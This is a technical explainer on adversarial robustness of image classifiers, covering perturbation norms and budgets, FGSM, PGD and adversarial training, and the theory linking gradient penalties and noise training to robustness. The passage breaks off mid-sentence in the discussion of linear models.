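# Smoothness and robustness to small input perturbations: the evidence on gradient penalties and training with noise

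## Perturbations, gradients and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered images "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on the subject, credit Battista Biggio and coworkers with finding the same weakness independently. Biggio is also a coauthor of the tutorial.

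One proposed remedy is to make the network smooth, so that a small change to its input changes its output only a little and should not flip the label. Two training methods aim at this directly. A gradient penalty adds to the training objective a term that grows with the slope of the loss at each training image. Noise training adds random noise to the images, which favours networks whose outputs are stable around each image. Adversarial training, the standard defence, searches for a damaging alteration of each image throughout training. Gradient penalties and noise training avoid this computationally demanding search. For years most researchers considered gradient penalties much weaker than adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, argued that this view depended heavily on the kind of network researchers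 had tested.

### A classifier and its two gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and returns a score for each class. The input numbers are usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input numbers, so a classifier for images of that size is a function on a 3,072-dimensional space.

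Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how wrong the classifier is on an image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class $y$ after the classifier's scores are converted into probabilities. The loss is about 0.11 when $p_y = 0.9$ and about 2.3 when $p_y = 0.1$.

The loss depends on the image $x$ and on the weights $\theta$, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so it has two gradients. The weight gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ has one entry per weight and describes how the loss changes with the weights when the image is fixed. Training moves the weights against this gradient to lower the loss. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel value and describes how the loss changes with the image when the weights are fixed. If the entry for some pixel value is 5, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss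 by roughly 0.05. An attacker can edit the image but not the weights, and so moves the image along the input gradient to raise the loss. The backpropagation algorithm computes both gradients.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make the model err as badly as possible. A random perturbation is drawn from a fixed distribution, such as Gaussian noise, without regard to the model. Adversarial perturbations can cause far more errors. In one experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial distortions caused errors on 100% of the images, while Gaussian noise of similar size caused errors on 2.2%.

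The field mostly uses two norms to measure the size of a perturbation. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a perturbation raises one pixel value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged, its $\ell_\infty$ norm is 0.04 and its $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.04^2} = 0.05$.

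The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms of a perturbation are always close when there are two pixel values but can differ widely when there are thousands, so a robustness figure means little without its norm. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest size an attacker may use. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 8/255. (Image files store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so this allows a change of eight steps.) An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 makes a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that $\ell_2$ budget could change a single pixel value by half the brightness range, which far exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

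The budgets below for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget for ImageNet, come from the public leaderboard of robust models in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). The other two budgets come from the experiments in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020).

| Dataset | Contents | Numbers per image | $\ell_\infty$ budget | $\ell_2$ budget |
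|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, 10 classes, 28×28 greyscale | 784 | 0.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 10 classes, 32×32 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | the same format, 100 classes | 3,072 | 8/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | photographs, 1,000 classes, usually 224×224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 3 |

SVHN, another small dataset, contains photographs of house-number digits at the same size as CIFAR-10 images. MNIST allows a far larger perturbation budget than the others because its digits are close to pure black and white. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that even MNIST has a limit, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could identify.

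These budgets are all meant to keep the true label the same for any perturbation within them. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly, and warns that results on such small images do not carry over well to larger ones. The first objection mainly concerns whether the benchmark resembles a real attacker. For the narrower question of whether smooth functions resist small changes, the budget serves as a standard for comparison, and it helps that most people use the same one. The second objection is harder to dismiss, since much of the early evidence on gradient penalties comes from small images.

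### Two notions of robustness

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give definitions that put both kinds of perturbation on the same footing. Let $E$ be the error set, meaning all the points in input space that the classifier gets wrong. Adversarial robustness is the chance that no error lies within $\epsilon$ of an input:

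$$P_{x \sim p}\,[\,d(x, E) > \epsilon\,]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images and $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. Corruption robustness is the chance that a randomly perturbed input is not an error:

$$P_{x \sim q}\,[\,x \notin E\,]$$

where $q$ is the distribution of images after the random change. Adversarial robustness thus depends on how near the error set comes to the image, and corruption robustness on how much of the noise falls inside it. A classifier can have a tiny error set that passes very close to every image, and then it does well by the second measure and terribly by the first.

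The two measures also usually use perturbations of different sizes. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value has a typical $\ell_2$ length of $0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5$ on a CIFAR-10 image, eleven times the usual adversarial budget. Researchers also test with corruptions that imitate natural damage, such as blur, pixelation and changes in brightness. The datasets CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply these at several severities, and the score is the average accuracy over all corruptions and severities.

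A misclassified image is already in the error set, at distance zero, so it counts as a failure at any budget. Adversarial robustness measured on a test set is therefore robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation within the budget. It can never exceed clean accuracy, the share that the model classifies correctly when unperturbed. Brau and colleagues also stress that a stable prediction need not be correct, since a model that is confidently wrong at an image may stay confidently wrong on all the images near it.

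### Attacks and adversarial training

Computing robust accuracy exactly would mean checking every point within the perturbation budget around every test image. This is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice researchers run an attack, an algorithm that searches near each image for a point the network misclassifies.

The simplest is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. It computes the input gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

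$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

One step is often not enough, because the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss a little way off. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step takes it outside the budget. Attackers commonly start PGD from a random point near the image and may run it several times.

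Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging perturbation $\delta$ of each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" approximated the inner problem with seven PGD steps. Each weight update then takes eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training. Gradient penalties and noise training are meant to avoid this extra computation.

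The errors an attack finds are real, but a better search might find more, so robust accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certificates, which prove that no error lies within some distance, supply lower bounds. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how loose the upper bound can be. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, but only 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Croce and Hein later ran a stronger battery of attacks on the released model and got 44.04%, so the one-step figure was too high by at least about twelve percentage points.

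That battery, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that shrink their own step size when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises a loss that does not change when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random, using the network's scores but no gradients. The mixture guards against gradient masking, in which misleading gradients keep an attack from finding errors that exist nearby. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark and uses it for its own measurements.

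### The smoothness hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues also gave the first explanation of adversarial examples in terms of smoothness, and they did it with Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function $F$ is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It is the most that the function can amplify a difference. A network is a chain of layers, each with its own constant, and the product of those constants bounds the constant of the whole. Ten layers that can each double a difference could in principle multiply it by 1,024. Szegedy and colleagues worked out such bounds layer by layer and found them large, which leaves room for two nearly identical images to receive very different scores.

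Although a small product proves that the scores are stable, a large one does not prove that they are unstable, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches. Even so, *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) repeats the expectation that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants should be more robust.

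Robustness also does not require a bound over all possible inputs. Any useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere, and a steep change does no harm far from any real image. So the hypothesis that matters for training is the local one stated by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, that robust models are "locally smooth around each data sample".

Their measurements on existing models fit it. They computed the average $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, for publicly available ImageNet networks. For an ordinarily trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, the average was 3,892, and AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. An adversarially trained Swin-B had an average of 37 and kept a robust accuracy of 56.16%. For the robust network, the norm averaged about 11 on images where a ten-step PGD attack failed and 76 where it succeeded. Croce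 and colleagues likewise found that, for a fixed architecture, standard training gives markedly less smooth classifiers than robust training.

This is good evidence of a correlation, but it does not establish that small gradients cause robustness, because adversarial training might produce both through some other mechanism. Testing for causation requires training a model only for small gradients and then attacking it.

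### Smoothness in the weights is something else

Machine-learning researchers also call losses smooth or flat in a different sense, which concerns changes to the weights rather than to the images. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) describes a method that looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low training loss. The aim is better accuracy on new images, not resistance to attacks. *Adversarial Defense via Local Flatness Regularization* (2019), however, uses "flatness" for the largest input gradient within the budget around an image, which is smoothness in the sense of the hypothesis.

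The two properties do have a mathematical link, which *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) sets out. An image enters a network only through the first layer, as the product $Wx$ of a weight matrix and the input. Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to $Wx$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is $W^\top g$ and the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is $g x^\top$, whose size is $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. It follows that

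$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \le \frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the most that $W$ can stretch a vector and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Low sensitivity to the first-layer weights therefore limits sensitivity to the image, provided that $W$ itself is not large. But the inequality concerns the gradient at the image itself, and an attacker moves away from it.

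Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, have since shown that flatness in the network's second-to-last layer implies robustness in a neighbourhood of the input, but not globally.

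## Theory of gradient penalties: the first-order argument

Penalising the input gradient makes sense as a defence if the gradient controls how much damage an attacker can do. Over short distances it does, because a smooth function is nearly straight close up. The first-order Taylor expansion of the loss around an image $x$ is

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta + O(\|\delta\|^2)$$

The dot product $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$ multiplies the change in each pixel value by the corresponding entry in the gradient and adds up the results. The rest of the change in the loss comes from curvature and shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, so for a small enough $\delta$ the dot product approximately equals the total change.

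An attacker who ignores the remainder only has to make the dot product as large as the budget allows. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, each pixel value can move by $\epsilon$ whatever the others do. The best attack is therefore the fast gradient sign method, and the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the pixel values share a limited total length. The dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, with equality when they point the same way, so the best perturbation follows the gradient and the loss rises by $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length. Hölder's inequality covers every case:

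$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \nabla_x L \cdot \delta = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is called the dual norm of the $\ell_p$ norm. This is the central lemma of *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019).

Suppose an image has two pixel values, the loss gradient is $(3, -4)$ and the attacker's budget is 0.1. Under $\ell_2$, the best perturbation is $(0.06, -0.08)$, which raises the loss by $0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5$, or 0.1 times the gradient's length of 5. Under $\ell_\infty$, the best perturbation is $(0.1, -0.1)$, which matches the signs of the gradient and raises the loss by $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$. With random signs, the average change would be zero, because the four perturbations $(\pm 0.1, \pm 0.1)$ change the loss by 0.7, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.7.

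The same arithmetic applies to the two Swin-B networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured. If their gradient norms refer to pixel values between 0 and 1, the predicted rise in loss at a budget of 4/255 is about 61 after ordinary training (a norm of 3,892) and 0.6 after adversarial training (a norm of 37). For comparison, a uniform guess among 1,000 classes has a loss of 6.9. The straight-line approximation is unlikely to hold as far as 61, but an attack can succeed with a much smaller rise.

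### Double backpropagation

Gradient penalties are much older than the study of adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, proposed one to make networks more accurate on new images. A test image usually differs a little from anything in the training set, so they wanted small changes in the input to leave the output alone. They developed the method further in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). The training objective becomes

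$$L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Drucker and Le Cun used a quadratic loss. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, rewrote the penalty for cross-entropy and tested it as a defence against attacks.

To minimise this objective, the training algorithm needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights. The penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the image, so a mixed second derivative appears:

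$$\nabla_\theta \|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 = 2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,\nabla_x L$$

The matrix in the middle has a row for every weight and a column for every pixel value. For a network with ten million weights and CIFAR-10 images, that is about 30 billion entries. Fortunately, training needs only the product of this matrix with one vector. That product is the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the image moves along $\nabla_x L$, and Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, showed how to compute it exactly without ever forming the matrix:

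1. An ordinary forward pass computes the loss.
2. An ordinary backward pass computes the input gradient.
3. A second forward pass computes how fast each neuron's value changes as the image moves along that gradient.
4. A second backward pass does the same for the quantities from step 2, including the weight gradient.

Each extra pass takes about as much computation as its ordinary counterpart, so training takes a constant multiple of the usual computation. Programmers no longer derive the formulas by hand. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) notes that Drucker and Le Cun worked them out only for networks with one hidden layer, and that automatic differentiation has since made the computation trivial to implement.

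### Equivalence with one-step adversarial training

Gradient penalties and adversarial training look like different methods, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that they coincide to first order when the attack takes a single step. Suppose that training averages the loss on each clean image with the loss on an attacked copy. Let $\delta^*$ be the perturbation of size $\epsilon$ that maximises the dot product, and write $\|\cdot\|_*$ for the dual norm. By the lemma, $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta^* = \epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_*$, and therefore

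$$\tfrac12\big[L(x) + L(x+\delta^*)\big] = \tfrac12\big[2L(x) + \epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_* + o(\epsilon)\big] = L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_* + o(\epsilon)$$

The right-hand side is the clean loss plus a gradient penalty with weight $\epsilon/2$. In the two-pixel example, the $\ell_\infty$ attack adds 0.7 to the loss on the attacked copy. This raises the average loss by 0.35, which is the penalty weight, 0.05, times the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm, 7.

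Training on a mixture of clean images and fast-gradient-sign attacks thus amounts to penalising the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, and training with $\ell_2$ attacks amounts to penalising its $\ell_2$ norm. If the training set contains only attacked images, the penalty's weight is $\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon/2$. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) uses that version.

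The weight updates agree too. Adversarial training normally treats the perturbation as a constant when it computes the weight gradient, even though the best perturbation, $\delta^*$, changes with the weights. Because $\delta^*$ maximises the dot product, a small change in it has no first-order effect on the maximum, so ignoring that change gives the right derivative wherever the norm is differentiable.

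The proof covers only attacks that take one step from the original image. PGD's later steps use gradients at other points, which the penalty does not measure. How much this matters depends on how quickly the gradient changes within the perturbation budget. It mattered little in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, at least for very small perturbations.

### Squared and unsquared penalties

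The equivalence gives a penalty on the norm of the gradient, but Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation penalises the square of that norm. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same name for their unsquared $\ell_2$ penalty.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive the squared version by changing what an attack costs. Under a hard budget, every perturbation up to size $\epsilon$ is free and anything larger is forbidden. Suppose instead that the attacker may use any size but pays $\|\delta\|^2/(2s)$, where a larger $s$ makes perturbations cheaper. Write $G$ for the dual norm of the gradient. To first order, a perturbation of size $t$ in the best direction raises the loss by $tG$, so the attacker maximises

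$$tG - \frac{t^2}{2s}$$

The derivative $G - t/s$ is zero at $t = sG$, where the net gain is $\frac{s}{2}G^2$. This is a squared gradient penalty with weight $s/2$. With $G = 5$ and $s = 0.02$, the attacker chooses a perturbation of size 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.5. Subtracting $t^2/(2s) = 0.25$ for the perturbation's size leaves a net gain of 0.25. If the gradient doubles, so does the perturbation, and the net gain rises fourfold to 1. Finlay and Oberman also allow for curvature. If curvature adds at most $Ct^2/2$ to the linear estimate of the loss, the weight becomes $\frac{s}{2(1-sC)}$, provided $sC < 1$. The penalised loss is then an upper bound on the loss under attack minus $t^2/(2s)$.

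For the hard budget, the gain is $\epsilon G$, which gives an unsquared penalty with weight $\epsilon$. Finlay and Oberman give the weight as $1/\epsilon$, which must be a slip, since it would make the penalty weaker as the attacker became stronger.

Unlike the unsquared penalty, the squared penalty acts most strongly on images where the loss is steepest and hardly at all on images where it is already flat. Suppose two images have gradient norms of 1 and 9 in one network and 5 and 5 in another. The unsquared penalty is 10 for both networks, but the squared penalty is 82 for the first and 50 for the second.

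### Finite differences

Double backpropagation is still slow for large networks, and Finlay and Oberman avoid it by measuring the slope directly. Let $u$ be the input gradient divided by its length. The loss at a point a short distance $h$ along $u$ gives the estimate

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{L(x+hu) - L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

In the two-pixel example, $u = (0.6, -0.8)$. Moving the input by $h = 0.01$ along $u$ raises the loss by about 0.05, so the estimated slope is 5 and its square is 25. The algorithm runs backpropagation to find $u$, then holds $u$ fixed and runs ordinary backpropagation again to differentiate the estimate with respect to the weights. Finlay and Oberman found this about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

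For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they replace $u$ with the signs of the gradient divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. This actually estimates the squared $\ell_1$ norm divided by $N$. The constant is harmless in training, but it makes a given $\lambda$ a much weaker penalty than it would be on the exact squared $\ell_1$ norm.

A finite difference also measures the average slope over a step of length $h$, which differs slightly from the gradient at the image. If the gradient there is small but the loss rises a short distance away, the estimate includes part of that rise. Finlay and Oberman consider this an advantage, because training then discourages curvature as well as slope.

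The finite difference makes the link to adversarial training exact. Take the unsquared penalty with weight $\epsilon/2$, let $u$ be the best attack direction of size 1, and set the step $h$ equal to the whole budget $\epsilon$. Then

$$L(x) + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{L(x+\epsilon u) - L(x)}{\epsilon} = \tfrac12\big[L(x) + L(x+\epsilon u)\big]$$

with no approximation at all. One-step adversarial training on a half-and-half mixture is a gradient penalty that uses a long finite-difference step. Finlay and Oberman's step of 0.01 is about a third of the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, although they measure it in $\ell_2$ length, where it is a far smaller move.

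### Vulnerability grows with the square root of input dimension

If robustness requires small gradients, it matters how large gradients are when nobody penalises them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied how their size depends on $d$, the number of input values. They keep the typical change per pixel value fixed at $\epsilon_\infty$, so an $\ell_p$ budget has to grow as $\epsilon_p = \epsilon_\infty d^{1/p}$. If the gradient entries have typical size $g$, their $\ell_q$ norm is about $d^{1/q} g$, and the first-order rise in loss is

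$$\epsilon_p\,\|\nabla_x L\|_q \approx \epsilon_\infty\, d^{1/p + 1/q}\, g = \epsilon_\infty\, d\, g$$

The result does not depend on the choice of norm. Vulnerability grows with image size unless the gradient entries shrink at least as fast as $1/d$.

Standard initialisation makes the gradient entries shrink more slowly. Before training, the weights are random numbers with variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron, which keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. If a single neuron is connected to all $d$ pixel values and its output is treated as the loss, the gradient entries are the weights. Their typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the rise in loss is $\epsilon_\infty\sqrt{d}$. With weights of exactly $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$, a change of 8/255 per pixel value can shift the output by 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 12.2 for an ImageNet image, which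 has 49 times as many values.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extend this to deep networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. They assume that:

- each ReLU is off half the time, independently of the weights;
- the neurons form layers, and no path crosses a layer twice;
- every weight has mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to its neuron;
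- weights in different layers are independent, and weights into the same neuron are uncorrelated;
- every input value has the same pattern of connections to the output, which is exact for fully connected networks and nearly so for convolutional ones.

The derivative of an output score with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all the paths between them, in which each active path contributes the product of its weights. The cross terms between different paths vanish in the expected square of this sum, which leaves each path with a factor of $\frac{2}{n}\cdot\frac12 = \frac1n$ for every neuron along it. With one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, $m$ paths connect a pixel value to the output, and each contributes $\frac1d\cdot\frac1m$. The total is $1/d$, which does not depend on the width $m$.

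A random walk shows why the cancellation does not depend on the architecture. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards, choosing at random among the incoming connections at each neuron. The product of the factors $1/n$ along a path is the probability of taking that path. Every walk ends at some input, so these probabilities sum to 1, and by symmetry each of the $d$ inputs accounts for $1/d$ of the total. The typical gradient entry is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$ for any network that meets the assumptions, as for the single neuron.

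Average-pooling layers, which replace a group of values with their mean, do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Their weights are fixed at $1/n$, smaller than the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$, so they damp the gradient. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections carry values past some layers unchanged, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply. Starting with smaller weights would not solve the problem, because in a deep network the signal would fade before reaching the output.

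Training destroys the independence the proof relies on, so the result for trained networks is empirical. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. After ordinary training, the average $\ell_1$ gradient norm still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ and vulnerability rose with it, while accuracy stayed the same. Copied pixels add no information, so the extra vulnerability must come from the networks rather than from harder data. Training with strong enough PGD attacks removed the growth.

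These experiments also showed a weakness of any method that controls gradients only at training images. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap grew with $\sqrt{d}$.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) goes beyond the first-order argument for random networks. It proves that in a random convolutional network with two classes, a single gradient step changes the predicted label with probability at least 0.95. When most of the image's values are not close to zero, the $\ell_2$ length of the step is of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, which is essentially the shortest possible. Earlier work had proved the corresponding result for fully connected networks, but for convolutional networks it had shown only that adversarial examples exist at a greater distance, without giving a method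 for finding them.

The sign of the network's output gives the label. With high probability, the output has size at most $a$, its gradient has length at least $C$, and the gradient changes by no more than $C/3$ anywhere within a distance $2a/C$ of the image. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore always has a slope of at least $2C/3$. Over a distance of $2a/C$, the output moves by at least $4a/3$, which is enough to change its sign. (Some extra work shows that one straight step also suffices.) Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had to rely on experiments to rule out large higher-order effects. Daniely and Mehalel instead prove a limit on how much the gradient changes, but they need a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ReLU. Their theorem also does not cover trained weights.

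### Higher-order terms and changes of label

A gradient penalty makes the loss flat only at the image itself. In a ReLU network the gradient can jump as soon as a unit switches on, and Finlay and Oberman point out that the loss may then rise quickly even though the gradient at the image is small.

Cross-entropy can cause the same problem without any jump. Let $f_k$ be the score of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability. The input gradient of the loss is

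$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \ne y} p_k\,(\nabla_x f_k - \nabla_x f_y)$$

so it shrinks as the wrong classes lose probability. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues take this as a sign that reducing ordinary errors also helps against attacks. But it also means that a confident network can have a tiny loss gradient and very steep scores. Suppose that there are two classes, that the correct one leads by 10, and that an attack within the budget can reduce the lead by 20 at a constant rate. The wrong class has a probability of about 0.000045, so the first-order estimate of the rise in loss is $20 \times 0.000045 \approx 0.0009$. In fact the correct class ends up 10 behind, the loss rises by about 10, and the label changes. A gradient penalty at this image would be almost zero.

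Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not always determine whether the predicted label is correct. With $K$ classes, the prediction is always right when the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, because the correct class then has more than half the probability, and always wrong when the loss is above $\log K$, which is 2.3 for ten classes. Between these values, whether it is right depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes.

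Finlay, Calder and colleagues turn the first-order estimate of the loss into an estimate of the distance to an error:

$$\epsilon(x) \approx \frac{\ell_0 - L(x)}{\|\nabla_x L\|_*}$$

where $\ell_0$ is the lowest loss at which the network gets the image wrong. For two classes, $\ell_0 = \log 2$. If the network in the two-pixel example starts with 90% confidence in the correct class, its loss is 0.105, and the estimated distances are 0.118 under $\ell_2$ and 0.084 under $\ell_\infty$. A budget of 0.1 is therefore too small to change the label under $\ell_2$ but large enough under $\ell_\infty$.

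The numerator matters as much as the gradient, so training that halves both the gradient and the gap $\ell_0 - L(x)$ leaves the estimated distance unchanged. Multiplying all of a network's scores by the same positive constant changes the loss and its gradient but none of the predicted labels, so the network's decisions don't determine the size of the gradient. Loss can also rise during ordinary training while accuracy improves. In one of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the test loss began to rise after about 40 passes through the training data, while the test error rate kept falling.

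## Theory of noise training and of random against worst-case perturbations

Noise training adds a fresh draw of random noise $\xi$ to an image each time the image is used in training. Because the noise has mean zero, the first-order change in the loss, $\nabla_x L \cdot \xi$, averages to zero. Any effect on the average loss must come from the second-order terms that the argument for gradient penalties leaves out.

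Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what those terms do. For small noise, they amount to a penalty on the gradient of the network's output. (Tikhonov regularisation is the general name for penalties on the derivatives of a fitted function.)

### Bishop's result for squared error

Take a network with a single output $f(x)$, a target $y$ and the squared error $(f(x)-y)^2$. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value. For small noise,

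$$f(x+\xi) \approx f(x) + \nabla f \cdot \xi + \tfrac12\, \xi^\top H\, \xi$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$. Now subtract $y$, square, and average over the noise. Odd powers of the noise average to zero. Because the noise values are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $(\nabla f\cdot\xi)^2$ is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2$, and the average of $\xi^\top H \xi$ is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,H$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}\,H$ is the sum of the second derivatives along each input coordinate. This gives

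$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\xi)-y)^2\big] = (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\mathrm{tr}\,H + O(\sigma^4)$$

The curvature term in Bishop's paper is half this size. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) give the correct coefficient in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*.

The curvature term can be negative, so if the output is too high at some image, the network can lower its training objective by bending the output sharply downwards around that image. Rifai and colleagues warn that noise training could encourage high curvature in this way.

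Bishop argues that the curvature term almost disappears at the optimum. The function with the lowest squared error outputs the average target for each input, and small noise changes that function only by order $\sigma^2$. Individual errors $f(x)-y$ can be large, but at a given input they average out to order $\sigma^2$, which leaves a curvature term of order $\sigma^4$. For example, suppose $f(x)=x^2$, the input is 1 and $\sigma = 0.1$. The slope is 2, so the gradient term is $0.01 \times 4 = 0.04$. The second derivative is also 2, so the curvature term is $+0.01$ for a target of 0.5 and $-0.01$ for a target of 1.5. If both targets are equally common, the curvature terms cancel, and the noise raises the average loss by about 0.04 (0.0403 exactly).

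Bishop concludes that the same function minimises the loss with noise and the loss with the gradient penalty, assuming plenty of data and a network flexible enough to output the average target everywhere. That is slightly too strong, because a term can be negligible at the optimum and still shift it. Suppose the targets follow $x^2$ exactly and the inputs are spread evenly along a line. With noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best output at a point $z$ is the average target of all the clean inputs that could have landed there, which is $z^2 + \sigma^2$. Minimising $(f-x^2)^2 + \sigma^2 f'^2$ instead gives $x^2 + 2\sigma^2$, so the penalty smooths the curve twice as much as the noise does.

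For a linear model the correspondence is exact. With $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ there is no curvature and there are no higher-order terms, so

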